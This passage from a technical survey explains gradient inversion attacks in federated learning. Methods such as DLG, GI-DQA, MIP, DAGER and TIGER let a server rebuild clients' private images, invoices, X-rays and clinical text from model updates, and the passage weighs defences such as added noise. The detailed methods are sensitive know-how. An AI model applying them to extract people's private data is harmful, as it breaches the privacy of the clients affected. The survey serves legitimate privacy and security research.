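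*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced this method, known as DLG. It compared the two gradients using squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. Earlier attacks had mostly inferred properties of the data or generated similar-looking images, but DLG recovered almost identical copies of pictures from four image datasets. It also recovered most of the wording of sentences from the gradients of BERT, a text-only model, by searching for embeddings and then looking up the closest words.

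The test conditions were favourable to the attack. The networks had random, untrained parameters, and the batches were small. For the image tests, Zhu and colleagues also replaced ReLU with a smoother function and removed strides, the steps with which a convolutional network shrinks an image. They did this because the search takes the derivative of a gradient, so the model must be twice differentiable.

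DLG searched for the image and its label together, and often found the wrong label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the server can read the label from the gradient of the final layer. In a classifier, each entry of that layer's error signal is the predicted probability of one class, with 1 subtracted if that class is correct. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the third is correct, the error signal is (0.2, 0.7, −0.9). Only the correct class has a negative entry. Each row of the weight gradient is one of these entries multiplied by the layer's input. After ReLU the input has no negative values, so the row with negative numbers identifies the label.

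In 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets, this rule always found the correct label, while DLG found it in 79% to 90% of cases. The rule works at any stage of training, but only on the gradient of a single example. It also needs the gradient of the final layer, which a client does not send if it applies LoRA only to a language model's attention matrices.

### Measuring the quality of a reconstruction

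Researchers usually compare reconstructed images with the originals using three measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR is better. If every pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels (dB). Reducing the error to 0.01 per pixel raises the PSNR to 40 dB.

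The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and patterns in small areas of the two images. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal representations of them. It is meant to reflect how different the images look to people. Identical images score 0.

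Badiya and colleagues report that, on small photographs, an attack that often put parts of the image in the wrong place averaged a PSNR of 15.8 dB, an SSIM of 0.34 and an LPIPS of 0.12. A version that largely corrected the misplacement averaged a PSNR of 25.9 dB, an SSIM of 0.79 and an LPIPS of 0.022.

PSNR can be misleading for documents. If 1% of the pixels on a white invoice are black, a blank page would score 20 dB, because 99% of its pixels are correct. A copy with every pixel off by 0.1 would also score 20 dB, though a person could read every word of it.

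### From untrained networks to trained ones

Geiping and colleagues found that the DLG search often failed on deeper or trained networks. They attributed this partly to the Euclidean distance. The length of a gradient mainly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction says more about the content. They therefore used the cosine distance, which ignores length:

$$D_{\cos}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

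Suppose the observed gradient is (0.03, 0.04). One guess produces (0.3, 0.4), which points in the same direction but is ten times as long. Another produces (0.04, −0.03), which has the right length but points at a right angle to the observed gradient. The second guess is closer by Euclidean distance (0.07 versus 0.45), but the first is closer by cosine distance (0 versus 1).

They also added prior knowledge about images to the objective in the form of total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Photographs have many smooth areas, so their total variation is much lower than that of random noise. The added term steers the search towards smoother images, which probably suits photographs better than documents, where every letter has sharp edges.

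The table below compares the two methods on 100 small photographs by average PSNR in dB. Both networks process only images. ResNet is a commonly used family of deeper networks.

| Network | Parameters | Euclidean distance, as in DLG | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small convolutional network | Trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet | Untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
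| ResNet | Trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The older method did far better on the network Zhu and colleagues had designed it for, but worse in the other three cases. The new method's images from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, even though their PSNR was lower.

The improvement came from both the cosine distance and a change of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the guess. In a separate test on ten images, the full method scored 20.1 dB. Going back to the Euclidean distance reduced this to 15.1 dB, and going back to DLG's optimiser reduced it to 5.1 dB. Removing total variation made almost no difference, at 20.0 dB.

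Geiping and colleagues also reconstructed larger photographs from a trained 152-layer ResNet, and a few recognisable images from a batch of 100. They assumed the server already knew the labels. Success depended heavily on the picture. The reconstructions of two fish photographs were clearly recognisable, but that of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

### Different inputs with nearly the same gradient

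A search can match the observed gradient closely and still find the wrong image. The simplest cause is that the update contains fewer numbers than the image. The 16 soft prompts described earlier give an update of 65,536 numbers, about a fifth as many as a 336 by 336 image contains, so in general the update cannot determine every pixel.

Larger updates can be ambiguous too. If a model already predicts the right answer for two images with near certainty, the error signals and gradients for both are close to zero. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) treats inversion as nearly impossible in this situation. Geiping and colleagues built a network that responds the same way wherever an object appears, and they could no longer recover the object's position. Badiya and colleagues found that, in vision transformers with LoRA, images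 with their patches in the wrong order could produce nearly the same gradient as the original. They attributed this partly to the frozen positional embeddings, for which the client sends no gradient.

Attackers can narrow the choice with better prior knowledge. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used a generative model $G$, trained on similar images, that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. Instead of adjusting every pixel separately, the server searches for the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ gives the gradient it received. This excludes noise and most other unrealistic images. Jeon and colleagues also showed that a server without a suitable generative model can train one from the gradients it receives over many rounds. According to Ren and Zhang, more recent attacks use diffusion models, the type behind many image generators.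 *Gradient Inversion of Multimodal Models* (Ben Hemo, Zolfi and colleagues, 2025) extended gradient inversion to vision-language models that answer questions about documents.

Prior knowledge can also add details that were not in the original. Even without a generative model, Geiping and colleagues saw reconstructions shift towards typical features of a class, such as bluer feathers on a bird. On an invoice, a generative model might fill an unclear area with a realistic but wrong account number. If the real and wrong numbers give nearly the same gradient, the server cannot distinguish them using the gradient.

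## Recovering images and documents from one client's update

How much a server can reconstruct from an update depends on which parameters the client trains. The most serious result so far on a vision-language model concerns clients that train the whole model. Clients that train only prompts, adapters, LoRA matrices or a final classifier send less, and attackers have mostly recovered small images from their updates, often poorly.

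### Training the whole model

Ben Hemo and colleagues attacked two models that answer questions about documents. Donut (156 million parameters) reads a page from its image alone. LayoutLMv3 (133 million) also receives the page's text and the position of each word from separate text-recognition software. The private data were 395 invoices from the dataset used in the invoice competition. In the main test, the client computed a gradient on one invoice, one question and its answer. The attacker was an honest-but-curious server or an eavesdropper who intercepted the gradient.

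The attacker also had the 90 blank templates used for the 395 invoices, so it knew the layout and only had to work out the fields that vary, such as names, dates and amounts. An attacker could realistically have templates for invoices and standard medical forms, but not for a letter or a handwritten note.

The attack, GI-DQA, first recovers the tokens of the question and answer, using methods developed for text-only models. It then searches for the page image over 5,000 steps, comparing gradients by both Euclidean and cosine distance. Small print makes this difficult, because a word may cover less than 1% of the page and contributes very little to the gradient. Ben Hemo and colleagues therefore added terms to the objective, known as priors, that favour images resembling printed pages:

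- Total variation favours small differences between neighbouring pixels, as in Geiping and colleagues' attack.
- A colour term adds up the differences between the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A grey pixel scores 0, while one with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.6.
- A text term uses a filter that detects abrupt changes in brightness. Its purpose is to sharpen the edges of letters.
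- A Gaussian term compares the image with a blurred copy of itself, to suppress specks of noise.

The priors start with a large weight that decays exponentially, so they shape the page early in the search and the gradient determines the details later.

The researchers ran text-recognition software on the reconstructed pages and counted the text segments it read with every character correct. GI-DQA recovered 70.1% of segments exactly on Donut and 82.1% on LayoutLMv3. The best earlier method on Donut, APRIL, which was designed for image-only transformers, recovered 5.8%. No earlier method exceeded 1.1% on LayoutLMv3.

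It is not clear that LayoutLMv3 leaks more than Donut. A second score, which gives credit for partly correct text, was 0.91 out of 1 for Donut but 0.68 for LayoutLMv3. An exact match counts as 1, so LayoutLMv3's score would be at least 0.82 if it covered the same segments with equal weight.

The 70.1% also depends on favourable conditions, as the table shows.

| Test | Segments recovered exactly |
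|---|---|
| Full attack on Donut | 70.1% |
| No priors | 42.6% |
| Priors with a constant weight | 5.1% |
| Question, answer or both unknown | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| Two invoices in the batch | 49.6% |
| Four invoices in the batch | 0.7% |
| After 30 training iterations | below 10% |

The colour prior raised recovery from 42.6% to 61.0%, and adding total variation raised it to 70.2%. Adding the other two priors made almost no difference.

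The attacker needs every token of both the question and the answer, in the right positions. A wrong answer changes the error signals throughout the model, and a wrong question changes the vectors that the model combines with the image. In either case, even the correct page would produce a gradient unlike the client's, so matching gradients would not lead the search towards it. The words need not make sense, since recovery was 71.9% when Ben Hemo and colleagues replaced the question and answer with random tokens that the attacker also knew. The headline figures therefore assume that the first stage of the attack has fully succeeded.

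A model that processes images and text together first extracts features from each separately, then combines them in a step called fusion. Gradients from the layers before fusion were the most useful to the attacker. With only the later gradients, the attack on Donut became slower and less accurate, and the attack on LayoutLMv3 failed. This may be because the layer that embeds image patches is linear and takes the pixels themselves as input, so its gradient consists of pixel values multiplied by error signals. After fusion, each input vector may already mix information from many patches and words. Clients training a LLaVA-type model often freeze the image encoder, so they never send the gradients of the layers closest to the pixels.

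Training reduces leakage because the model learns to use less of the page. Ben Hemo and colleagues compared which parts of a page Donut used when it processed the date "06/05/22". With random parameters, it used broad areas of the page, but after fine-tuning it used mainly small areas relevant to the answer. The trained model's gradient therefore contains little information about fields unrelated to the question. A client that joins late in training exposes less of the page, although the answer itself may still be sensitive.

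Ben Hemo and colleagues tried two defences. The first adds random noise to the gradient. Noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-8}$ left 44.0% of segments recoverable, but $10^{-7}$ reduced this to zero. They warn that this much noise may harm training, and they derived no formal privacy guarantee. The second, Safe Template, adds faint noise to the blank forms that organisations publish, so that an attacker starts from a page that produces the wrong gradients. Changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, in a pattern calculated to disrupt the attack, reduced recovery to 0.25%. But this works only if the attacker has no clean copy of the form, and anyone who has received an invoice from the organisation may have one.

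### Training prompts or adapters

Clients can adapt CLIP to a classification task without changing its encoders. They train soft prompts, which go into the text encoder along with each class name, or adapters placed after the encoders. *MIP* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an honest-but-curious server can learn about the client's image even when all the trained parameters are on the text side.

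This is possible because CLIP scores each class by multiplying the image's vector $x$ by a text vector $t_i$ for that class, so the score is $s\,x\cdot t_i$, where $s$ is a constant. If the model gives class $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the correct class is $c$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial t_i} = (p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=c])\,s\,x$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=c]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the third class correct, the three gradients are $0.2sx$, $0.7sx$ and $-0.9sx$. All of them lie along the image's vector, and only the correct class's gradient points the opposite way. A server that had these gradients would know both the label and the direction of the vector. Since CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, the direction determines the whole vector.

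The server has to estimate these gradients from the parameters that the client trained. An adapter after the text encoder is only a few layers away from $t_i$, but the whole text encoder sits between $t_i$ and soft prompts. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary gradient-matching search through that encoder, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. MIP instead runs the encoder forwards twice, once with the prompts from before the client's step and once with those from after it. It then divides the change in each text vector by the learning rate to estimate the gradient. By the chain rule, this estimate is the true gradient multiplied by a matrix that depends on the text encoder, so it can point in a different direction from the true gradient, although Zhou and colleagues call it accurate.

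The server then searches for an image whose vector fits the estimate. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 small images, one at a time. Reconstructions of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels, had an average PSNR of 15.5 dB with soft prompts, 17.4 dB with a text adapter and 21.9 dB with adapters on both sides. Reconstructions of photographs were much worse, at 9.2 to 11.3 dB for CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and 6.8 to 10.2 dB for photographs of 64 by 64 pixels.

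These scores are low. A blank image in a photograph's average shade would score 12 dB if the photograph's pixel values had a standard deviation of 0.25. The averages also leave out every search that ended in random noise. Some reconstructions still showed the main shapes of the original, but the attack does not recover fine detail in photographs.

Larger image encoders made reconstruction even harder. Quality and the chance of success fell steadily as Zhou and colleagues added convolutional layers, and with even a few of CLIP's residual blocks, a good reconstruction was almost impossible. This is because the server has to work through the image encoder to find an image that matches the estimated vector, although it can estimate the vector without going through the text encoder. PEFTLeak, a later attack on adapters, gets around such limits by having a malicious server tamper with the model's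 weights.

### Training LoRA matrices

Attacks on LoRA have had more success, though mainly on image-only models and small pictures. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, attacked vision transformers trained with LoRA. They reconstructed low-resolution images, including those from CIFAR-10, relatively well, but larger photographs from ImageNet poorly.

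Badiya and colleagues reduced the problem of misplaced patches by changing the model that clients train. Instead of leaving the positional embeddings frozen, the server gives every transformer block its own and has the clients train them. For one image, if $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and the block receives $x_j + p_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_j} = d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the error signal at that position. A LoRA gradient adds up contributions from all positions, so it does not directly record which patch each one came from. The gradients of the positional embeddings keep the positions separate.

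The researchers used ViT-Small, an image-only transformer already trained on ImageNet. The server knew the correct labels and searched for the images with Jeon and colleagues' method, using a generative model trained on similar images. The table gives the average PSNR in dB for gradients from a single image.

| Images | Ordinary model | Trainable positional embeddings in every block |
|---|---|---|
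| CIFAR-10 photographs, 32 by 32 pixels | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| Cars, 64 by 64 pixels | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Celebrity faces, 128 by 128 pixels | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Handwritten characters | 11.3 | 22.1 |

The faces were clear enough to identify the person, but this test may overstate how well the attack works. The generative model was trained on CelebA-HQ, a selection of photographs from the CelebA collection that supplied the private images. Badiya and colleagues state that the two sets did not overlap, but the model could still have been trained on other photographs of the same people. The handwriting result is more convincing in this respect, because that generative model was trained only on CIFAR photographs.

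The extra embeddings helped much less without a generative model. On CIFAR-10, they raised the PSNR of images reconstructed by GradViT, an older attack on vision transformers, from 15.0 to 16.6 dB, but slightly lowered the PSNR for APRIL.

How the LoRA matrices are initialized also affects the result. The 25.9 dB score came from initializing both matrices with random values. With the usual initialization, where $B$ and the first gradient of $A$ are both zero, the score was 23.5 dB. Starting from a model already trained on CIFAR reduced the score much further, to 17.7 dB.

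Most of these tests used a LoRA rank of 128, which is high. At that rank, the gradient contains about 3.5 million numbers, over a thousand times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The LLaVA update described earlier contains only about 25 times as many numbers as the image. But even at rank 16, the trainable embeddings improved PSNR by 10.7 dB.

Larger batches were a greater obstacle to recovery. On CIFAR-10, PSNR fell from 25.9 dB for a single image to 21.0 dB for a batch of 4, 13.7 dB for 16 and 11.8 dB for 32. Positional embeddings separate the patches within one image, but all images in a batch share the same embedding at each position, so their error signals mix.

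The attack was also weak when clients took several local steps. When each client held 16 images and took two to eight steps before sending an update, PSNR was 13.1 to 13.6 dB, compared with about 11 dB for the same search on the ordinary model. GradViT scored slightly higher, at about 14 dB, without changing the architecture. The new attack did better on LPIPS, at about 0.10 against 0.20.

Badiya and colleagues also tested two simple defences on single CIFAR-10 images. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, barely reduced the SSIM of the reconstructions, from 0.79 to 0.77. This is expected, since the attack uses cosine distance and clipping changes a gradient's length but not its direction. Random noise worked better, reducing SSIM to 0.31 at a standard deviation of 0.01 and to 0.03 at 0.1. Noise also made the trained model less accurate, and these tests give no formal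 privacy guarantee.

### LoRA on vision-language models

The supplement to Badiya and colleagues' paper describes one test on a vision-language model, SigLIP. The client trained on four CIFAR-10 images, each captioned "This is an image of" followed by the class name, and the server knew the captions. The published pictures show better reconstructions with the trainable embeddings than without them, but the supplement gives no scores. Real captions would be harder for the server to know because they don't follow a fixed template with ten possible endings.

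SigLIP also has no language model that writes answers. In the available test on a LLaVA-type model, which does have one, the attacks failed. *Don't Send What You Don't Need* (Syfullah and Khalil, 2026) applied DLG and iDLG to the LoRA gradients of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with LoRA only on the language model. Even without a defence, the attacks recovered almost nothing, with a PSNR of about −3.7 dB. PSNR cannot fall below zero when both images have valid pixel values, so the search had probably diverged.

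That result does not establish that LLaVA-type models are safe. DLG and iDLG also recovered nothing from Donut, but GI-DQA later recovered most of the text. An attack that used document templates, known questions and answers, or a generative model might do better on LLaVA. However, GI-DQA relied mainly on gradients from layers before fusion, which a client does not send if it trains LoRA only in the language model.

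### When the server chooses the architecture

Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious. They point out that the server normally defines the architecture, and theirs does so before training begins. It does not add hidden parameters or interfere with how clients train. They also argue that the extra embeddings benefit clients by making the model more accurate, whereas a malicious server might distribute a worse model to make its attack easier.

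With the added embeddings, accuracy rose only slightly, from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.1 percentage points) and from 84.4% to 85.0% on the car images (standard deviations 0.3 and 0.4). Other researchers have proposed similar embeddings purely to improve accuracy, so a server could have a legitimate reason to use them. But a server that adds them to reconstruct private images is acting maliciously even if it follows every later step of the protocol, because it has altered the model to extract data.

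Clients would find this kind of server hard to detect. PEFTLeak and *MineGrad*, an attack on LoRA in vision transformers, both need tampered weights, which a client may be able to detect. But trainable positional embeddings are an ordinary component, and a client could not tell from inspecting them why the server added them. Clients could avoid the problem by agreeing to train only a published model with its original architecture. The 15.8 dB result applies to such a federation, unless the published model already has trainable embeddings in every block.

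### Training only the final classifier

If a client freezes everything except the final classifier, its gradient depends on the image only through the embedding that the frozen network produces. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested how much such a gradient reveals with their image-only sketch model. Their client took a single training step on five sketches of a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. They chose sketches that the model misclassified, because large errors produce informative gradients.

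The server first tried to find the labels with a version of iDLG's rule, choosing the five classes with the most negative bias gradients. Four of the five were correct. It missed the line because the model had confidently mistaken the triangle for a line, which cancelled out the negative signal from the real one. The server then scored all 252 possible sets of five classes, using the weight gradients as well, and found the correct set. This result depended on how heavily the score counted the weight gradients. Weightings between about 0.0008 and 0.019 worked, and Perifanis and Pavlidis used 0.01.

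The server recovered much less of the drawings. It started from public sketches of the same classes and adjusted them until their gradient almost matched the client's, reducing the mismatch from 10.86 to 0.016, but the results were standard examples of each class, not copies of the private sketches. For example, the client's triangle was a single diagonal stroke, but the server reconstructed a neat triangle. Average PSNR was 8.7 dB, worse than the 10.4 dB of an empty canvas. Some trace of the originals remained, since average SSIM was 0.130, compared with 0.055 when the researchers matched reconstructions with the wrong sketches.

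Giving the server the correct labels did not improve the recovered images. Many different sketches of a class have similar embeddings and therefore produce almost the same gradient. In a medical federation, this similarity could hide the details of a scan but still let the server infer the diagnosis.

### Separate models for images and text

In some federations, clients train one model on images and another on the accompanying text, and send a gradient for each. Zheng, Cao and colleagues, in *MMGIA* (2025), used the connection between an image and its caption to reconstruct both more accurately. The two models are not a vision-language model in the usual sense, because neither processes the other's input.

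An honest-but-curious server first reconstructs the image and the text separately, using existing attacks. It then uses CLIP to convert each reconstruction into a vector. It averages the two vectors, giving more weight to the reconstruction whose gradient better matches the client's, and adjusts the image and text so that their vectors move towards this average. The server repeats both stages until the two vectors are similar enough. For example, if the text attack has recovered "black dog", the adjustment steers an unclear image towards a black dog.

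The researchers tested 100 images from each of three datasets. They mainly used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with each gradient computed from one example. The table gives the average SSIM of the reconstructed images.

| Dataset | Best attack on images alone | MMGIA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs with template captions | 0.876 | 0.927 |
| Flickr30K photographs with written captions | 0.446 | 0.517 |
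| OpenI chest X-rays with radiology reports | 0.379 | 0.479 |

For the X-rays, replacing CLIP with PubMedCLIP, a version trained on medical images and text, raised SSIM to 0.652. SSIM fell to 0.531 with batches of two examples and 0.317 with batches of four. The method also improved text recovery. On Flickr30K, a score based on the longest sequence of words shared with the original caption rose from 51.9 to 60.7 out of 100.

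The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores. Zheng, Cao and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.853 for plain DLG on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, but Geiping and colleagues found that DLG's search did badly on both trained and untrained ResNets. MMGIA's text score for the X-ray reports is also inconsistent. It is 51.6 in the batch-size test and 67.2 in the differential-privacy test, for what appears to be the same set-up.

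## Recovering questions, answers and captions from one client's update

A person can still read a reconstructed image of an invoice if every pixel is slightly off, but a small error in recovering text can change what it says. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, about 50,000 in the text-only model GPT-2, and if the search ends slightly closer to "540" than to the correct "450", the server gets the wrong total. But the fixed list also helps the attacker, who can check each token on it against the gradient. Researchers have tested the main attacks of this kind only on text, without images.

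Studies that reconstruct a client's text from its update usually score the result with ROUGE, a family of measures from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a client's sentence "The dog bit the man" that the server reconstructs as "The man bit the dog". The reconstruction reverses the meaning but scores 100 on ROUGE-1, 75 on ROUGE-2 and 60 on ROUGE-L. ROUGE also gives an account number no more weight than the word "the".

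### Words in the embedding table

If a language model uses its embedding table only to look up input tokens, the rows for tokens that aren't in the text don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero. For the question "What is the total?", only the rows for those words and the question mark have nonzero gradients. The server can identify the words from these rows without a search, but not their order. For a batch, it gets one combined list for all the examples.

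This fails when a model uses the same table again at the output, as GPT-2 does. There the model scores every token $v$ as a possible next token by multiplying its vector $e_v$ by the final hidden vector $h$. For one prediction, the output's contribution to the gradient is

$$(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = c])\,h$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $c$ is the correct token. Every token gets some probability, so every row becomes nonzero, whether or not the client used the word. Rows for words in the text may still stand out by their size. Llama 2, the basis of LLaVA-1.5's language model, keeps the two tables separate.

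Clients can close this leak by freezing the table. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that this does not make the model less useful. Clients that apply LoRA only to attention matrices already send no gradient for the table.

### Testing each word against the gradient

The DAGER attack uses the gradient of an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens, so it does not need the embedding table's gradient. The layer's query matrix is a linear layer, so each row of its gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors and lies in their span, the set of all such sums. *DAGER* proves that the gradient's rows have the same span as the inputs if there are fewer tokens than the layer has input dimensions and the tokens' error signals are linearly independent. The vector for every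 word the client used then lies in that span, and the vectors for other words almost certainly do not.

The earlier example of a mixed batch had the inputs (2, 5, 1) and (4, 1, 3), and a gradient with the rows (3, 3, 2) and (2, −0.4, 1.6). The server could not separate the inputs by division. Suppose the inputs are the vectors for "total" and "450". The two gradient rows span the plane of vectors $(a, b, c)$ with $7a - b - 9c = 0$, and the server can check whether every vector in its vocabulary lies in that plane.

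| Word | Vector | $7a - b - 9c$ | Distance from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | (2, 5, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 450 | (4, 1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 540 | (4, 2, 3) | −1 | 0.09 |
| date | (1, 3, 2) | −14 | 1.22 |

On a real model, DAGER works as follows:

1. It calculates the span of the query matrix's gradient in the first attention layer.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, at each possible position, it calculates the vector that this layer would receive. It keeps the tokens whose vectors are close enough to the span.
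3. It builds sentences from these tokens. It runs a possible opening through the first block of the model, tests the result against the gradient of the second attention layer, and adds another token if the opening passes.

The third step is efficient for decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama. In these models, a token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can confirm a sentence one word at a time. In a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first test narrowed the possible opening words to fewer than 300 of GPT-2's tokens, and the second narrowed them to the correct 32.

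In encoders such as BERT, each vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences. DAGER recovered single sentences from BERT perfectly, but with batches of eight its ROUGE-1 score fell to between 37 and 74, depending on the dataset.

When a model learns to predict the next token, the last token of a text is only a target, never an input, so DAGER cannot recover it. If the client's software adds an end marker after the answer, the token DAGER misses is that marker, not part of the answer.

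### When there are too many tokens

If the batch in the example contained a third word outside the plane, the span would fill the three-dimensional space, and every word in the vocabulary would pass. The same happens in a real model once the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension, the length of the model's internal vectors. *DAGER* tested this with sentences from film reviews, and the table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

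| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (768 dimensions) | Llama 2 7B (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

Larger models therefore expose more text to this attack. DAGER also recovered a single 512-token passage from GPT-2 without error, so a text's length alone does not prevent recovery.

With LoRA, the test fails in the opposite way, by rejecting correct words. This happens when there are more tokens than the rank, because the rows in the gradient of $A$ then don't span all the inputs. At rank 1, the server in the example might receive only the mixture (3, 3, 2), which is not a multiple of either word's vector.

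DAGER's own LoRA test avoided this by using a rank of 256 and batches of four short sentences. The attack scored about 95 on Llama 3.1 8B, after three epochs of training to move the matrix $B$ away from zero.

### Larger batches

Two later attacks overcome the limit set by the hidden dimension by using the span as a guide rather than a strict test. The first, *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026), ranks words by how well they fit the gradients of the separate attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. It then assembles likely sentences, favoring fluent ones, and calculates the gradient each would produce. It picks the sentence whose gradient best matches the client's, subtracts that sentence's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. A single layer's gradient has millions of entries, so the attack can still use it to tell whole sentences apart when its span no longer rules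 out any words.

Meerza and colleagues' attack, FedSpy-LLM, adjusts made-up embeddings until their gradient matches the client's, with a penalty when they leave the span. It then orders the recovered words by trying each one in each position and comparing the gradients. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for both attacks, with DAGER on the same task.

| Attack | Model | Text | Batch size | DAGER | New attack |
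|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | Film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | Film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 |
| FedSpy-LLM | GPT-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 32 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| FedSpy-LLM | GPT-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 128 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| FedSpy-LLM | GPT-2 | Clinical notes | 16 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| FedSpy-LLM | GPT-2 | Clinical notes | 128 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

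GPT-J-6B has 4,096 dimensions, so eight full-length reviews would just reach the limit. With 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, but they label most of the scores for smaller batches ROUGE-L in one part of the paper and ROUGE-2 in another. On Qwen3-8B, also with 16 reviews, SOMP scored 83.5 in English and 72.8 in French. Li and Li suggest that French is harder because the model splits it into more tokens.

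FedSpy-LLM's advantage over DAGER is less certain. Meerza and colleagues measured a score of 75.3 for DAGER on 32 film-review sentences, where its developers had reported 98.0. In another test, they report a perfect ROUGE-2 for DAGER but a ROUGE-L of 63.7, which is hard to explain if every pair of adjacent words was right. At a batch size of 128, FedSpy-LLM recovered no more than a third of the words from GPT-2.

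### Adapters and LoRA

Some federations freeze the language model and train only adapters, which compress each vector to fewer values and then expand it again. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attacked models that have an adapter directly after the embedding layer. For each neuron in the compressing layer, the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get a mixture of the input vectors. It checks the embedding of every token in the vocabulary against the span of these mixtures. Then it assembles sentences from the tokens that match, discards those that fail checks of grammar and meaning, and tests the rest against the gradient of a second adapter.

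This attack can recover at most as many different tokens as there are neurons in the compressing layer. In the main tests, that was half the model's hidden dimension, or 640 for GPT-2 Large and 1,792 for Qwen2.5-7B. The attack perfectly recovered batches of 128 sentences on all three datasets with Qwen, but on only one with GPT-2 Large. On the other two, ROUGE-1 fell from 100 with batches of 32 sentences to 0 with batches of 64.

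Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is harder to attack because its tokens draw only on earlier ones, but Qwen's do too, so the narrower adapter is a more likely explanation. Their comparison with DAGER on BERT is unreliable because the DAGER scores they report are identical to those published for training the full model.

FedSpy-LLM did much worse on adapters than Chen and colleagues' attack. With batches of four short sentences on Llama 2 7B, its ROUGE-1 score was 96.6 when the client trained the full model, 55.7 with a form of LoRA designed for federated learning, and 41.1 with adapters. DAGER's scores were 100, 48.7 and 38.1. Chen and colleagues probably did better because their first adapter receives the word vectors directly and is unusually wide. In both studies, training fewer parameters reduced what the server could recover, but a federation loses most of this protection if it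 places a wide adapter right after the embedding layer.

### Dropout, noise and rounding

Many models train with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. The server has no record of which ones, so even if it guessed the text correctly, the gradient it computed would differ from the client's. GRAB, an attack by Feng and colleagues, alternates between two searches, one for the words and one for their order. During the word search, it also estimates which neurons were switched off. It does not require the length of each sentence.

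On BERT-type models without dropout, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text. With dropout and a frozen embedding table, its recovery rate was up to 48.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's. GRAB seems less suited to decoders, since it scored 19.7 on ROUGE-1 when Li and Li ran it on GPT-J-6B with eight long reviews.

Noise is a particular problem for DAGER's strict test. In the example, "540" is only 0.09 from the plane. A little noise in the gradient tilts the plane, and then there may be no threshold that accepts "450" and rejects "540".

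In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced the test with a search. Their attack adjusts a made-up word vector until it and the vectors it produces are as close as possible to the spans in the first 15 layers, then chooses the nearest word in the vocabulary. Using many layers reduces the effect of an error in any one. They tested the attack on Gemma-3-4B, a decoder, with 16-token passages. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

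| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 1 passage | DAGER, 8 passages | TIGER, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 83.9 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.0 | 94.1 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.0 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 |

Noise at these levels barely affected the trained model's accuracy. It gave no formal privacy guarantee, because the researchers did not limit the size of each example's gradient before adding the noise.

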